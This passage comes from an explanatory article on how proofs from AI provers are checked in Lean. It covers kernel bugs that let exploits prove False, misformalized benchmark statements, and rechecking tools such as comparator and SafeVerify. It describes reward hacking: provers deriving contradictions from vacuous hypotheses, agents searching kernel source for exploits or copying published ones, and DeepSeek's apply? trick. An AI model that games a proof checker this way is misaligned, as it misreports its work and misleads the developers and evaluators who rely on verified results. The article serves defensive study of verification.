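The other August bug concerns the same principle, that all proofs of a proposition are equal. If one could read a Boolean from a proof, a proof containing `true` would still equal a proof containing `false`, and reading both would show that `true` equals `false`. The kernel therefore tests whether a structure is a proposition before it allows reading any of its fields. If it is, the kernel allows reading only the fields that are themselves proofs.

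The test computed the universe of the structure's type and checked whether it was `Prop`. When the computation got stuck before producing a universe, the kernel treated the type as a non-proposition and allowed the read.

The exploit in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* declares a family of types in a form that computes to `Prop`, so the kernel accepts it as a family of propositions. It then substitutes a definitionally equal expression on which the computation gets stuck, after which the kernel lets the exploit read a Boolean from what is still a proposition. The exploit does not need the faulty cache. A variant in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* extracts the data through recursors instead of a projection, so a repair limited to projections would not have stopped it.

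Lean's developers made the kernel report an error when the computation gets stuck. They then found a copy of the old test in another kernel file and fixed that copy too.

According to Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.33.1, nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof. This time, the proof did not require combining two unrelated bugs.

### What independent kernels are worth

In March 2026, de Moura argued that an attacker must defeat all the independent kernels at once to get Lean users to accept a false theorem. Lean (2026) similarly claimed, in slides for a June talk, that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone".

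Let Aᵢ be the set of invalid proofs that kernel i accepts. To fool n kernels, a proof must lie in all the sets:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Even if two kernels each make only very rare mistakes, an attacker can fool both if a single proof of `False` can exploit a mistake in each. If each kernel wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, at random and independently, both would accept only one in a million, but an attacker doesn't pick proofs at random.

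The known bugs affected the main kernels in different ways. lean4lean in this table is the checker from Carneiro's Lean4Lean project:

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Accepted the exploit | Lacked this bug, but an old version accepted the Collatz proof through another | Had the same bug |
| Stuck test for propositions | Accepted the exploit | Accepted the exploit | Probably unaffected, according to Lean's developers |
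| Order-dependent cache | Accepted the exploit | Rejected both exploits | Current version rejects the Arena's test |

In July, one person with AI assistance defeated several kernels. This refutes the reading of de Moura's argument that doing so is too hard to worry about. lean4lean would probably have accepted the Collatz proof too, because it shared the official kernel's bug. Carneiro had translated lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the official code, so the two kernels were not independent on that point.

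The Collatz proof did have to defeat each kernel, and it failed as soon as someone ran an up-to-date nanoda. De Moura concluded in the postmortem that independent checking still works if users keep both kernels current. That is fair for the July case, but the August case is harder to reconcile with it. A single mistake in the test for propositions was enough to get past both the official kernel and nanoda, and updating would not have helped until someone found the mistake.

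Separate programmers may have made the same mistake because they learned the rules from the same source. Thomas, one of the two people in the bet, complains that Lean's type theory has no complete mathematical specification and in practice is "whatever the kernel accepts". Anyone who writes a new kernel therefore has to consult the old one, and can easily copy its mistakes.

The Arena has many more kernels than these three, though not all of them are independent. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that began as a copy of nanoda, and so started with all of nanoda's bugs, but changes how it compares proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch in Rust, which recomputes some information that other kernels take from the exported file. It checks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes, so rechecking proofs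 with such a kernel takes little time.

In the Arena's results for the Collatz bug, 15 of 19 programs reject the exploit, two accept it, one crashes, and one declines to give a verdict. The two that accept it are an old official kernel and a program called parse-only. These results offer limited reassurance, because most of the programs are current versions whose developers could have fixed them after the bug became public. The cache exploit still gets past rpylean and nyaya, as well as the old official kernel.

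Sonanoda once rejected every invalid proof in the Arena, which had 49 at the time. The Arena has since added tests for bugs that nobody knew about then. Its collection is good at preventing old bugs from returning, but a perfect score doesn't rule out new ones.

### How well AI models find kernel bugs

Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search several kernels for proofs of `False`. The search found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the model had received more expert help on some systems than on others, so the counts don't measure the systems' relative reliability.

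The zero for the official kernel is even weaker evidence of soundness than that caveat suggests. VulnCheck's entry lists all versions before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to the Collatz exploit, so the search missed an existing bug. Within months, people using other models had found this bug and several more.

As far as the public record shows, all of these were deliberate searches. De Moura has said that AI companies' systems sometimes exploit implementation bugs, but gave no figures. He is in a good position to know, since the companies report bugs to his team. But implementation bugs include ones outside the kernel, such as the missing warning in Lean 4.9.0 that DeepSeek's prover exploited and the mismatches between compiled code and logical definitions. His statement therefore makes it plausible that models exploit Lean's software during training, but doesn't establish whether any of them has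 exploited the kernel.

In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in a Zulip thread that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make an invalid proof look believable. OpenAI's August bug reports make the question of whether AI systems do this more pressing. Max, the other party to the bet, notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI looked for all these bugs on purpose or found some of them when a model cheated in training.

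A model that only writes proofs is very unlikely to find one of these exploits by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce. The cache exploit, for example, needs hash codes that coincide in one pass and differ in the next, and it takes up about 5,500 lines in the Arena's export format. But an agent that can read the kernel's source code and run experiments can search for the right constants. It could also copy a finished exploit from the Arena, which publishes them as tests. A training harness that stays on an old version of Lean is exposed to every exploit published since.

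Max wins the bet, and $256 for charity, if within a year someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community forum, and it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed. The flaw can be either a misleading formal statement or a bug in Lean.

Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and because it can be very hard to tell what code does by reading it. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, and worries about small exploits hidden in huge amounts of generated code. But he doubts that a fake would survive two days of scrutiny. An exploit designed to get past a kernel tends to fail when someone inspects it another way. The elaborator rejects the bad declaration from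 the Collatz proof when it is written as ordinary source code, and clicking on the declaration in Lean's editor produces an error. An exported proof also contains no code that could interfere with such an inspection.

This is a good argument about a famous conjecture. It offers little protection in training, where nobody spends two days on each accepted proof.

### What a verified kernel would add

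Testing and comparing kernels can reveal bugs, but ruling them out requires a mathematical proof that the kernel's code accepts a term only when Lean's rules allow it. An attempt to prove this for the old official kernel would have failed at nested inductive types, because the proof would require every argument to be well typed and the code did not check the phantom ones.

Carneiro has verified only parts of Lean4Lean so far. He also plans to use it to justify future changes to Lean's kernel and type theory before anyone adopts them. Inductive types, especially nested ones, are among the last large areas left to verify, and most of the bugs described above occurred there. Lean4Lean could contain the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was a translation that nobody had yet verified.

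A correctness theorem also needs an exact statement of the rules, and people have not always agreed on the rules for inductive types. While reviewing the July fix, Arthur Adjedj raised a related kind of declaration that the fix did not cover. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* allowed checkers to either accept or reject the declaration, because it isn't known to lead to a contradiction and nobody had decided whether it should be legal. Lean 4.33.1 rejects such declarations.

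Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler constructions and then checks the result, which should fail if the translation is wrong. The difficult part therefore no longer has to be trusted. According to Lean's developers, lean-inductive-models catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits for the cache bug. Lean 4.33.1 has a smaller safeguard of the same kind, in which the kernel generates a recursor and then checks that the recursor's computation rule agrees with its type.

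Even a verified kernel depends on the software it runs on. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an exploit could create so many references that the count overflowed. Lean would then free an object that the official kernel was still using, and the exploit could use this to prove `False`. Old versions of the arithmetic library GMP could also return wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases included one of these versions until August.

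A proof about Lean4Lean's source code would not have ruled out the overflow, because Lean4Lean is a Lean program and relies on the same runtime. Nanoda is written in Rust and was not affected.

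## Valid proofs of badly formalized problems

A model can prove the theorem it was given, using only the standard axioms and a kernel with no bugs, and still not have solved the original problem. This happens when the Lean translation of the problem is wrong, an error that no fix to Lean would prevent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that most benchmarks now come from language models that translate problems automatically, so such misformalizations are common.

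A misformalized theorem can be too easy to prove, which gives the model an undeserved reward. It can also be false, in which case no valid proof exists and a correct solution to the original problem earns nothing.

### Contradictions, omissions and conventions

*FaithformBench* tests how models translate reasoning that contains deliberate errors. *FaithformBench* (2026) includes this theorem, written by one of the models:

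```
theorem my_favorite_theorem (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) :
    3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no natural number x satisfies the hypothesis h. The theorem makes a claim only about values of x that satisfy h, so it would be true with any conclusion. Such a theorem is called vacuous. If x were a real number, 3^(x+2) would be 9 · 5 = 45, and the theorem would be false.

Translators also leave out conditions. A textbook exercise, quoted by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup among those whose size is a power of p.) The Lean version does not require p to be prime:

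```
theorem exercise_4_5_14 {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (hG : card G = 312) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

A prover can choose p = 1. The subgroup containing only the identity then qualifies, and it is normal in every group.

A missing condition can also create a contradiction. One problem in the FormalMath collection assumes that for every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The Lean version also assumes this for n = 0. In Lean's library, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the assumption becomes 0 = 1.

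Some omissions are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a linear algebra theorem for omitting the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions, because Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice.

Other errors come from Lean's conventions for operations that are normally undefined:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
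example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 2
```

Lean's functions must return a value for every input of the right type. Subtraction on natural numbers therefore stops at 0, division by zero gives 0, and the square root of a negative real number is 0. These rules can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. For example, t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 in ordinary arithmetic when t = 2. But if t is a natural number from 1 to 6 in Lean, 12t is larger than t², so Lean computes the subtraction as 0 and the whole expression as 180. A theorem stating that the expression equals 160 exactly when t = 2 is therefore false.

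Li, Shui and colleagues (2026), in *Maestro*, describe a Putnam problem that was mistranslated into Lean. The problem asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational for certain power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The translator wrote `f 1/2`, which Lean reads as f(1)/2. Lean also assigns 0 to a divergent infinite sum, so f(1), the sum of the coefficients, is always a whole number, and f(1)/2 is always rational.

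To avoid such errors, Joseph Myers, who maintains a collection of olympiad problems in Lean, adds a hypothesis that the divisor is not zero when a problem's hypothesis contains a division. If the conclusion contains a division, he requires the prover to show that the divisor is not zero as well. He leaves these conditions out only when they are obvious. He explained this in *ProverBench* (Rute, Zhu and Meiburg, 2025), a forum thread that Jason Rute started about a collection of problems DeepSeek released with its prover.

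Lean can also hide a translator's mistake. If a theorem uses an undeclared name, a feature called `autoImplicit` may silently declare it as a new variable. One ProverBench theorem assumes that some z equals xᵐ + yⁿ, but its conclusion is about a different z that Lean added this way. Niels Voss disproved the theorem in one line. Zhu recommends turning the feature off, as do Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

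### How many statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues presented their audit at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They checked five benchmarks and their forks, 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total. Their programs produced 4,833 findings and classed 398 as mechanically certified. (One passage gives 399, but the rows of the results table add up to 398.) These are the results for one version of each benchmark:

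| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F (Yang's version) | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing the number of findings by the number of problems would not give an error rate. The audit counts seven versions of miniF2F separately, and two of them contain the same statements, split differently into training and test sets. One statement can also produce several findings.

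Most findings are warnings that the checker could not prove a required condition. For example, it reports a division by b if it cannot prove that b is not zero, even though b may never be zero. On ProverBench, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings it reviewed.

Even the certified findings need care. Axioms in problem files account for 199 findings, all in ProverBench, and apparently for about half of the certified total. The checker recognizes an axiom by its declaration and doesn't test whether it is false. Zhu pointed out that some of these axioms only record an earlier part of the same problem. Others are disastrous. One file describes a function T and adds this axiom:

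```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

The author meant one particular T, but the axiom applies to every additive function from pairs of integers to integers. Eric Wieser applied it to the function that is always 0, which gives 0 = 3.

Audits that judged each statement separately give better estimates of error rates. *Ground False* (2026) examined 367 ProofNet statements and found 104 to be mathematically false. Another 100 were not false but differed from the original problem, so 56% were unfaithful in total. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in miniF2F and discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of its problems.

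Human translation and review reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems translated and reviewed by hand. Later audits by AI models found translation mistakes in 11 of them.

### Scores can move either way

To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. The corrections could not have lowered either model's score, because every original was unprovable.

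Other corrections lower pass rates, as happened when provers were tested on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet that strengthens statements that were too weak. miniF2F has similar weak statements. One olympiad problem requires proving an inequality and finding when equality holds, but a widely used Lean version requires only the inequality, so a prover gets full credit without finding the equality cases.

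If a benchmark contains both kinds of error, they can partly cancel, so the overall score could look about right even though it gives credit for the wrong problems.

### Two proofs from contradictory hypotheses

An early version of CombiBench mistranslated a problem from the 2011 olympiad shortlist. The problem is about an infinite word W, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period N. It assumes N > 2ⁿ for a positive integer n and asks for a proof that W contains at least n finite words with a certain property. The hypotheses were:

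```
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last line is meant to make N the minimal period by stating that no smaller number is a period. But it includes N' = 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period in Lean's sense. N is larger than 2ⁿ and therefore larger than 0, so the last hypothesis also states that 0 is not a period. This short proof would work:

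```
exfalso
exact hW' 0 (Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN)
  (by simp [Function.Periodic])
```

The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, and the next line derives the contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a longer, similar proof that they say was written by an unnamed model. Neither proof contains anything about the finite words. Requiring N' to be positive fixes the statement.

The second case, `mathd_algebra_275`, is in the test half of miniF2F. The original problem gives the value of a power of the fourth root of 11 and asks for another:

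```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

On paper, 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8, so the answer is (1/5)² times the eighth power of the fourth root of 11, which is 121/25. In Lean, however, the exponent `1 / 4` is a division of natural numbers and equals 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, the hypothesis h becomes 1 = 1/5.

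According to the thread by Rute and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved the problem by deriving a contradiction from h, while Kimina Prover did not solve it. Zhu showed that the command `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numbers in h, is enough to prove the theorem. Harmonic, which develops the prover Aristotle, had already corrected the problem in its version of miniF2F. Kimina's developers fixed theirs on the day of the discussion.

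Rechecking the proof would not have revealed the problem, since DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs also pass the strictest axiom check in *ProofGate*.

### Is this reward hacking?

The prover proved the formal statement it was given, so in one sense it did what it was asked to do. Deriving a contradiction is a normal part of mathematics, and someone who notices that the hypotheses are impossible has understood the statement better than someone who doesn't. The trick behind DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs, by contrast, produced no theorem.

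The reward is still a false positive if the designer wanted a solution to the original problem. It seems reasonable to blame a single case on the problem set, and to call it reward hacking when training has taught a model to look for formalization errors.

Training can give a model an incentive to look for contradictions in a problem's hypotheses. An honest solution to an olympiad problem may need a long and original argument, while deriving a contradiction may take two lines. Unlike the `apply?` trick, this works only on vacuous problems, but checking for a contradiction takes a model almost no compute. Lean's `first` combinator tries one tactic and moves on to another if it fails, so a single proof can try both a contradiction and an honest argument. Even a small share of vacuous problems in training could therefore reward a model for routinely checking for contradictions.

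There is little direct evidence that models learn to exploit formalization errors. Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. He based this on the `mathd_algebra_275` proof, which shows that the model could use a contradiction, but not that training had made it more likely to look for one. Rute also thought DeepSeek's model might have solved some ProverBench problems through contradictory axioms, but he didn't identify any such problems.

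Paired training runs, like those Helff and colleagues ran on logic puzzles, would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published any for contradictory statements. The closest evidence comes from Tan's Dafny experiments, in which models learned to exploit weak specifications.

The incentive is stronger when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write program specifications and gives no reward for the precondition `requires false`, which no input can satisfy, or the guarantee `ensures true`, which every program meets. Without this rule, a vacuous specification that passes verification could earn more than a meaningful one that fails. The rule is a precaution and isn't evidence that the model had learned to write vacuous specifications.

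### Trying to prove the opposite

A theorem usually has the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)". A Lean proof of its negation, "there is an x with H(x) and not C(x)", shows that the theorem is false. Li and colleagues disproved 22 benchmark theorems this way. Their prover reports possible counterexamples as it works, so it can stop trying to prove a false statement. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, similarly accepts a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, so that an agent isn't blamed for failing to meet it.

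Trying to prove a theorem's negation can't detect vacuous theorems. If no x satisfies the hypotheses H, then no x satisfies H and violates the conclusion C, so the negation is false. The method also can't detect theorems that are true but too weak. On ProofNet, even a perfect prover would find only the 104 false statements and miss the other 100 unfaithful ones. Failing to prove the negation doesn't show that the theorem is true, because the negation may be hard to prove.

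In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute suggested that ProofNet should have asked provers to prove or disprove each statement. A training harness could do the same, which would give models credit for recognizing false statements.

### Searching for counterexamples

A program can also look for counterexamples by trying specific values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries values from small domains, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and found 79 counterexamples across all versions. It can miss a theorem that fails only for large numbers or for an unusual function.

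*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) translates Lean statements into numerical calculations and tests them at sample points. The paper applies this check to a set of 400 graduate-level problems from *Beyond Compilation* (2026). The check flagged 41 statements labeled correct in the dataset, and expert review confirmed a defect in every one.

Many of those defects were in the original problems. For example, one problem claims that for any function f that is complex-differentiable on a neighborhood of the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0, a single constant C satisfies

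|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every natural number m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. With f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when z is close to 0. The Lean translation was faithful, so comparing it with the original would not reveal the error.

Numerical tests can miss a formula that fails only at isolated points. They also don't detect when a Lean theorem covers fewer cases than the original problem, because the theorem is true wherever they test it.

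### Checking that the hypotheses are possible

Ammanamanchi and colleagues look for vacuous theorems by having Lean's automatic tactics search for a contradiction in the hypotheses. This method finds contradictions such as x < 0 and x > 0, but it can miss one that depends on deeper mathematics.

Mei and Douglas instead test a finished proof by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless proposition, `VacQ`, and running the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never used the original conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

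One example concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The original source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contained all of them in order of increasing real part. No such sequence exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Every language-model judge accepted the statement, and its proof compiled, but the `VacQ` test detected the impossible assumption.

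The test needs a finished proof, but a training harness has one whenever it is about to give a reward. The test can miss a vacuous proof that begins by splitting the conclusion into parts, because `VacQ` has no parts to split. On the *Beyond Compilation* problems, the vacuity checks, which also look for trivial proofs, flagged 23 statements, and 10 of those were false alarms. Some correct theorems need contradictory hypotheses. For example, a proof that no object has certain properties may assume that one exists and derive `False`.

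A translator can rule out contradictory hypotheses by giving an example that satisfies them all, but such an example doesn't show that the conclusion is meaningful. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of algebra problems, lists translations whose conclusion is just `True`, or that define the main concept as `True`. *AIProver* (2026) acknowledges that its vacuity check accepts a theorem stating n = n.

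One can also test the formalization of a problem with a unique answer by trying several answers. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) points out that a faithful statement should let Lean accept only one value. In the faulty version of `mathd_algebra_275`, the theorem still holds with 7 in place of 121/25. If the prover supplies the answer, the harness must also limit the answer's form. A prover asked for all real x with x² = 4 can answer `{x | x^2 = 4}`, which Lean accepts although it only repeats the question.

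### Asking a language model

A language model can compare the Lean statement with the original problem and look for any kind of difference. In *Beyond Compilation*, two models grade each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation passes if it compiles and both grades are at least 9.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct. It did worst on the category that includes contradictory hypotheses.

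Mei and Douglas compared newer models with their own method, which combines language-model judges with the numerical and vacuity checks. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the second is the share of correct statements that the method rejected:

| Method | Mathematical functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
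| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |

The first dataset favors the combined checks because Mei and Douglas built it from their own project and added deliberate errors modeled on past mistakes. But the combined checks also accepted the smallest share of wrong statements on the other two datasets. The `VacQ` test could not contribute to those results because neither dataset had finished proofs.

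Repeated review by a model doesn't always catch wrong statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, found three that several rounds of AI review had missed. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking a statement when its proof remains unfinished for a long time. This helps catch false statements, but usually not vacuous ones, because they are easy to prove.

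The rejection rates in the table matter less for training than for evaluation. For a developer with plenty of problems, discarding 45% of the correct ones may be worthwhile to remove most of the bad ones. Doing the same to a benchmark of 100 problems would leave a much smaller and possibly easier test.

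## How to recheck a proof from an untrusted prover

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended, but a harness can rule out most other loopholes by rechecking a proof after Lean accepts it. The Lean Language Reference describes four checks in order of strength and reserves the strongest for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI".

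### The editor, the axiom list and lean4checker

In the VS Code editor, two blue check marks appear next to a Lean theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. A build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. At this level Lean checks the submitted file only against itself, since the file supplies the statement, the notation and any axioms. The file's metaprograms also run in the same process as the kernel. The marks appear even if the theorem uses an earlier lemma whose proof is a `sorry`.

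Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a proof depends on, including those used by its lemmas, so it reveals a `sorry` in any of them. The user compares the list with Lean's three standard axioms. But the command runs in the same process as the submitted code, which could have tampered with the result, and it doesn't check whether the theorem statement is the intended one.

lean4checker runs after the build, in its own process. It reads the declarations that Lean stored in the .olean file and sends them through the kernel again. This exposes theorems that a metaprogram, or a bug in Lean's handling of parallel proofs, added without a kernel check. Normally the tool takes the file's imports as given. The option `--fresh` makes it replay them too, which can take much longer. According to Reservoir's *Deprecated*, a notice in Lean's package index, the tool now comes with Lean under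 the name leanchecker, starting with version 4.28.0.

lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel, so it can't find errors in that kernel. It also assumes that the .olean file has a valid format, and the user never specifies which theorem to expect. Mario Carneiro remarked in Rute's thread about a better checker that a well-formed .olean file could be empty.

### comparator

Henrik Böving developed comparator to support AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI models. Whoever sets the problem writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A configuration file lists what to check:

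```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["ten_is_even"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the steps that follow:

1. Lean builds the challenge in a sandbox, where the process can write only to the project's build folder and to device files.

2. In a second sandboxed process, a program called lean4export writes the compiled declarations out as text.

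3. The solution goes through the same two steps.

4. comparator reads both texts. It checks that the named theorems have identical statements and that every definition behind those statements is identical too.

5. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.

6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned on the option, through nanoda.

The export to text matters because .olean files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking. In *FRO's new verifier*, a thread by Rute (2025), Böving explained that an attacker who took over the export process could only send comparator different text, which would still have to pass the later steps. If the same attack succeeded inside comparator's own process, it might make comparator print "accept". The export also stopped Hanson's malformed number.

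Users of comparator still have to trust the challenge file, its imports, the sandbox and at least one of the kernels. Trusting the sandbox carries some risk because landrun, the sandboxing program, has a known vulnerability. The recommended command includes an extra setting to guard against it until Linux 7.1 fixes the problem.

The user must also not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox before the check, because a metaprogram in the solution could have rewritten the challenge. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, another thread by Rute (2025), Boris Alexeev objected that people normally compile a solution many times as they work on it. Rute replied that they can, as long as the challenge file is somewhere safe and the final check uses a fresh machine. A training harness can meet this condition by keeping the challenge off the machine the model works on.

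comparator requires the two statements to match term by term, so it can reject honest work. Eric Wieser pointed out in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a thread by Patel (2025), that identical source text in two files can produce different terms, because Lean may reuse helper definitions under different names. Testing for definitional equality is more lenient but has a similar problem. Thomas Zhu reported that the developers of Seed-Prover, ByteDance's prover, used this test for their final submissions. It rejected a few proofs because an added `open Classical` line had changed the statement, and the developers inspected those by hand.

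Some challenges leave a definition for the prover to fill in. For example, a challenge about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might leave a proposition called `Answer` undefined and require a proof of `RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer`. The prover is meant to define `Answer` as `True` or `False`, but it can define it as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove the equivalence in one line. Because comparator would accept this, a person or another program has to review every such definition.

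### SafeVerify and LeanParanoia

GasStationManager's SafeVerify also compares a submission with a reference, but works directly on two .olean files. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it replays both files through Lean's kernel. It then checks that every theorem and definition in the reference appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. Definitions must also have the same bodies, unless the reference leaves them unfinished.

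Under that exception, if a finished function g in the reference calls an unfinished function f, the submission may change the body of g as well. Anyone who sets a problem that leaves f unfinished therefore has to protect g in some other way.

SafeVerify doesn't sandbox the build or export the files as text, so the user has to trust the .olean format. It also doesn't replay imports. Carneiro noticed that someone who controlled an imported file could put malformed declarations there and nothing would check them. This is harmless if each submission is a single file and the harness supplies the library. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify to check some submissions.

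Oliver Dressler wrote LeanParanoia for cases where no reference file exists. The user gives it the name of a theorem in a compiled project. According to Reservoir's *LeanParanoia*, the tool checks everything the theorem depends on for `sorry`, extra axioms, unsafe definitions and replaced functions. It also replays the declarations with lean4checker and searches the source text for suspicious patterns such as `local instance`.

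Without a reference, LeanParanoia can't detect that a model has proved a different theorem under the expected name. The search for `local instance` would catch Rute's redefinition of `+` but would miss some other ways of writing it. According to its documentation, the tool can't guarantee complete soundness, and critical proofs should be compared with a trusted challenge.

### Which check stops which loophole

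This table shows what each check catches on its own. The last column assumes that the user permits only the three standard axioms.

| Loophole | Clean build | Axiom list | lean4checker | SafeVerify | LeanParanoia | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden placeholder | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes, for `sorryAx` | Yes |
| Altered statement | No | No | No | Yes | Some patterns | Yes |
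| Added axiom | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled evaluation | No | Yes | Up to Lean 4.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process tampering | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the sandbox holds |
| Kernel bug | No | No | No | No | No | Sometimes, with nanoda |
| Misformalization | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The axiom list catches hidden placeholders only if the harness treats a missing theorem as a failure. Even then, the bug in Lean 4.19.0 could defeat the check.

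lean4checker's answer on compiled evaluation depends on the version. Up to Lean 4.28, the replay of a `native_decide` proof failed because lean4checker can't run the compiled code. It should accept the ordinary axioms that newer versions use instead.

Replaying a proof through the kernel finds theorems that bypassed it, but may miss a malformed object. A second kernel helps against a bug in the first only if it rejects the proof that exploits that bug. In July 2026, one exploit combined a bug in Lean's kernel with another in nanoda, a second kernel for Lean, so Lean's release notes advise users to update both.

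### Would comparator have caught the apply? bug?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call comparator an important step but say it doesn't address the `apply?` bug, because the bug "operated below the tactic layer". This seems mistaken. In Lean 4.9.0, the bug suppressed an error message, but Lean never stored the theorem. comparator looks for the named theorem in the compiled solution instead of relying on messages, and none of the three DeepSeek proofs would have put one there.

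When Rute asked about exploits that stop Lean before it adds a theorem, Böving replied that if something isn't in the .olean file, "we also don't believe it". His argument rests on comparator's design, since the tool came out after the bug and nobody appears to have published a run of it on the affected proofs. SafeVerify also requires the theorem to exist, and GasStationManager adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 to check DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions.

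The audit's remark is right in a narrower sense, because comparator doesn't repair Lean's messages. If a harness bases rewards on those messages and uses comparator only for the final benchmark results, a model can still learn the trick, although its invalid proofs won't count in the published score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues themselves recommend using strict checks in the reward and inspecting the output of `#print axioms`, which would also have exposed the missing theorem.

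They also suggest writing benchmark problems with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Lean adds a theorem with a `sorry` to its environment, so a model could "prove" the theorem by citing it, whereas `proof_wanted` records the statement without adding a theorem. This precaution is sensible for a harness that reads only Lean's messages, but one that checks axioms can already catch the trick, because the citing proof depends on `sorryAx`.

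### What an audit of published proofs reveals

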